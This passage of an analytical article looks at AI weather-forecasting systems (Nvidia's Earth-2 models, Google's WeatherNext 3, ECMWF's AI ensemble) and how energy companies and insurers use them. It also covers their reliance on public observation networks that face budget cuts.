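Part of that 25% may come from comparing an ensemble with a single forecast. On the CRPS, a well-calibrated ensemble with bell-shaped errors scores about 29% better than its own average issued as a single forecast. If the team scored HRRR as one forecast, the new system's central forecast may be no more accurate than HRRR's. Matching HRRR two days earlier would still be a considerable achievement, and Xcel needs the probabilities. If a shutoff costs $2 million, a wildfire costs $400 million and one in ten such windstorms would start a fire, shutting off the power is worth the cost once the chance of the windstorm passes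 5%. Counting deaths, which this example leaves out, would lower the threshold and make a larger ensemble more useful.

This is the strongest case for Earth-2 in the energy industry so far because it has a named baseline and real measurements. However, the speakers come from Xcel and Accenture, so it is the builders' own account.

### Eni's gas demand, weeks ahead

Eni, the Italian energy company, is testing FourCastNet and CorrDiff to produce probabilistic forecasts of weather and gas demand weeks ahead. Nvidia doesn't say what Eni would do with the forecasts, but a gas supplier could use them to decide how much gas to buy early and how much to leave in storage.

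The demand calculation needs individual members as well as their average. People heat their homes when it is cold but don't use negative gas when it is warm. A common approximation is

$$\text{heating need} = \max(18 - T,\ 0)$$

where $T$ is the day's average temperature in °C. If half the members predict 14°C and half predict 22°C, the average temperature is 18°C, which implies no heating at all. Averaging the heating need over the members gives 2 degrees, which is the correct expectation.

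Fifty ensemble members are enough to estimate expected demand. A supplier worried about a cold spell with a 1% chance would want at least 1,000, because only about ten of those would show it. Three weeks ahead, however, the members are close to a random sample of the season's weather, and adding more can't recover the information the forecast has lost. FourCastNet3 also doesn't include sea temperature, which changes slowly and can help forecasts at this range.

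No results from Eni's tests appear to be public, but a study of electricity demand in Milan gives some idea of what to expect. *Probabilistic Load Forecasting for the City of Milan* (Bonanno and Collino, 2025) compares two ways of predicting demand weeks ahead. The ensemble method produced a demand forecast from the weather ensemble, while the quantile method estimated the range of demand statistically, with settings for each lead time. Both were more reliable than assuming the usual demand for the time of year, and the quantile method did better than the ensemble method beyond the third week. Eni might therefore gain more from calibrating its demand model than from generating more weather forecasts.

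I also expect downscaling to help less with gas demand than with rain or wildfire winds. National gas demand depends mostly on whether a large mass of cold air reaches Italy, and downscaling doesn't change that part of the forecast. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* tested this by refining a ten-member, 100 km ensemble of the kind used for forecasts weeks ahead. The scores for the large-scale atmosphere didn't improve, and the refined ensemble had more spread than the detailed physics ensemble it was supposed to resemble. Local detail could still help with a single city or mountain valley.

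Eni is unlikely to lack computing power. Its newest supercomputer, completed in June 2026, has nearly 14,000 GPUs made by AMD, an Nvidia competitor. Eni's *HPC7, supercomputer at the service of energy* lists uses such as carbon storage, batteries, biofuels and fusion, but doesn't mention weather or gas demand. This omission is weak evidence about Eni's Earth-2 tests, because Eni could easily run them elsewhere.

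### What Nvidia has released since January

Nvidia released Global Data Assimilation on 16 March 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, according to its *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026). The release completed the set announced in January. In principle, a company can now produce a 15-day forecast from raw observations without a physics model.

A company using the network still has to supply the observations. Nvidia trained and tested the network on an archive from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, covering 2000 to 2022. A company that wants a forecast for tomorrow has to maintain a live feed of similar data. Nvidia warns in *earth2studio.models.da*, the documentation for this part of its software, that the interface may change without notice. A weather service would probably want a more stable interface before relying on it.

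Another drawback is that the network gives only one best estimate of the present atmosphere, while ECMWF starts each ensemble member from a slightly different estimate. Gupta and colleagues found that FourCastNet3 ensembles started from the network's estimate had too little spread in the first days. Users would have to add their own perturbations.

The European version of StormScope followed in the autumn. Earthmover's article of 21 October 2026, written jointly with Nvidia, describes two-hour forecasts in ten-minute steps. The two companies built the system as a demonstration for an Nvidia conference in Berlin. They were mainly concerned with delay, because once the network runs quickly, downloading satellite images and delivering the maps can account for much of the wait. The article is useful to anyone building such a service, but it doesn't show that a European weather agency has adopted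 one.

A version of StormScope from Colorado State University may matter more to insurers. Nvidia's *Colorado State University Develops Real-Time Hailstorm Forecasting Model Using StormScope* describes how a team there retrained the model to forecast severe hail. An insurer could use such forecasts to warn customers to move their cars.

Nvidia has also deprecated *AI Weather Analytics with Earth-2*, a template for building forecasting applications, and tells users to move to something else. Companies that keep their own copies of the open models are less exposed to such changes.

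### What users could choose instead

Google launched WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026 and offers it through Search, Gemini, Maps and its cloud service, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 64-member ensemble that forecasts up to 15 days ahead, with a new forecast starting every hour. The model predicts surface variables in hourly steps on a grid of about 11 km, including solar radiation, cloud cover and wind at 100 metres, close to the height of many turbines.

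Google's forecasts look like a better match for a grid operator or a solar company than FourCastNet3, which has six-hour steps and a 28 km grid. They would not replace F3, because their 11 km grid is still too coarse for Israel's local rain. They also would not suit someone who needs thousands of ensemble members, since customers get 64. Users can generate as many members as they like with Earth-2, or with the older WeatherNext 2, whose weights are open.

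ECMWF's AI ensemble, in operation since July 2025, is probably the easiest choice for an organisation that wants a forecast without running a model. ECMWF promised open access and round-the-clock support when it put its earlier single-forecast AI model into operation. A company using downloaded weights would have to arrange its own support.

Energy traders already use ECMWF's AI forecasts. According to Energy Connects' *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded*, the AI model can produce a raw forecast in three minutes once it has the data, while the physics model takes 30 minutes. Prices react to each new forecast, so traders may care more about receiving it 27 minutes sooner than about having extra ensemble members. Jua and MetDesk serve this market, so they compete partly with a public forecast.

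Other companies sell forecasts based on their own measurements. Spire, for example, uses data from its own satellites to predict wind and solar output for the Texas grid, according to T&D World's *Spire Expands AI-Driven Wind and Solar Forecasting to ERCOT* (2025). This data could give Spire an advantage because rivals can't download it.

### Why they all depend on public observations

Switching between these models does little to protect a user against a loss of observations, because the models rely on much the same data. Gupta and colleagues note that almost all AI weather models start from an analysis made by a physics-based system, which depends on satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. Public agencies operate or pay for much of this network.

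WeatherNext 3 uses satellite images directly, but it still needs ECMWF's analysis. At 14:00 UTC, its newest satellite image is from 13:00 and its newest analysis is from 06:00. ECMWF's short forecast from 06:00 fills part of the gap. WeatherNext 3 also depends on ECMWF for training data. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in May 2026, Google included months of experimental data from the new version in the training, to give the network as much of that data as possible.

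Nvidia's Global Data Assimilation removes the physics model but needs about 10 million measurements for each analysis. These include microwave readings from American and European weather satellites and data from balloons, aircraft, buoys and surface stations. StormScope-EU depends more heavily on a single source, the European Meteosat satellites.

Gupta and colleagues' tests happen to show what missing data can do. Their 2022 data had gaps of up to a month in some satellite readings, which they suspect were errors in preparing the archive. During the gaps, the error in most variables rose by 5–10%, with larger swings in the height of the 500 hPa surface. If forecast errors double each day, starting with an error 10% larger costs only about three hours of useful forecast:

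$$24 \times \log_2(1.1) \approx 3.3 \text{ hours}$$

So losing some sensors for a while would not ruin the forecasts. But this result is a global average, and a gap over the Atlantic could hurt the forecast for a particular hurricane far more. The network also uses only the latest 24 hours of observations. A physics-based system carries forward information from earlier observations, which should make it less sensitive to a long outage.

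Rasp and colleagues trained part of WeatherNext 3 on weather station data, and its temperature forecasts had strong biases in places that have always had few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They reduced these biases by adding values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts at 2,000 random locations an hour. The network therefore learned about those places from a physics-based system, which is also less reliable where it has few measurements.

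Governments are now cutting the weather observation network. Millan (2026), in *Defunding of Weather Observation Makes Planet More Unpredictable*, reports a World Meteorological Organization estimate that observations worth about $10 billion are at risk worldwide. Celeste Saulo, its head, said some key measurements have already declined. She is particularly worried about American ocean observations, because no other country could replace them at a similar scale.

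Gupta and colleagues expect their network to accept data from new sensors that resemble those it was trained on, and from other kinds after some retraining. An energy company could fill some gaps with measurements from its own wind farms. These might improve its forecast for the next few hours, but would help little in forecasting a storm still far out at sea.

AI developers have started to share more data too. On 13 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) released two of the company's datasets, one of global rainfall and one of combined satellite images, each covering decades. In Google's internal tests, the rainfall data matched gauges and ground radar better than a widely used NASA product. An insurer could use the rainfall data to train or check a rain network like the one JBA needed for the Elbe. But both datasets are built from public satellite measurements, and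 extending them will require new measurements.

Budget cuts that reduce weather observations would affect some insurance uses sooner than others. Forecasts of losses from an approaching hurricane would get worse immediately because they need observations from the past few hours. Event sets would be affected more slowly because they can start from the decades of weather already in ERA5. But insurers would have fewer measurements of wind and rain in new storms, which they need to check whether their simulated extremes are right.
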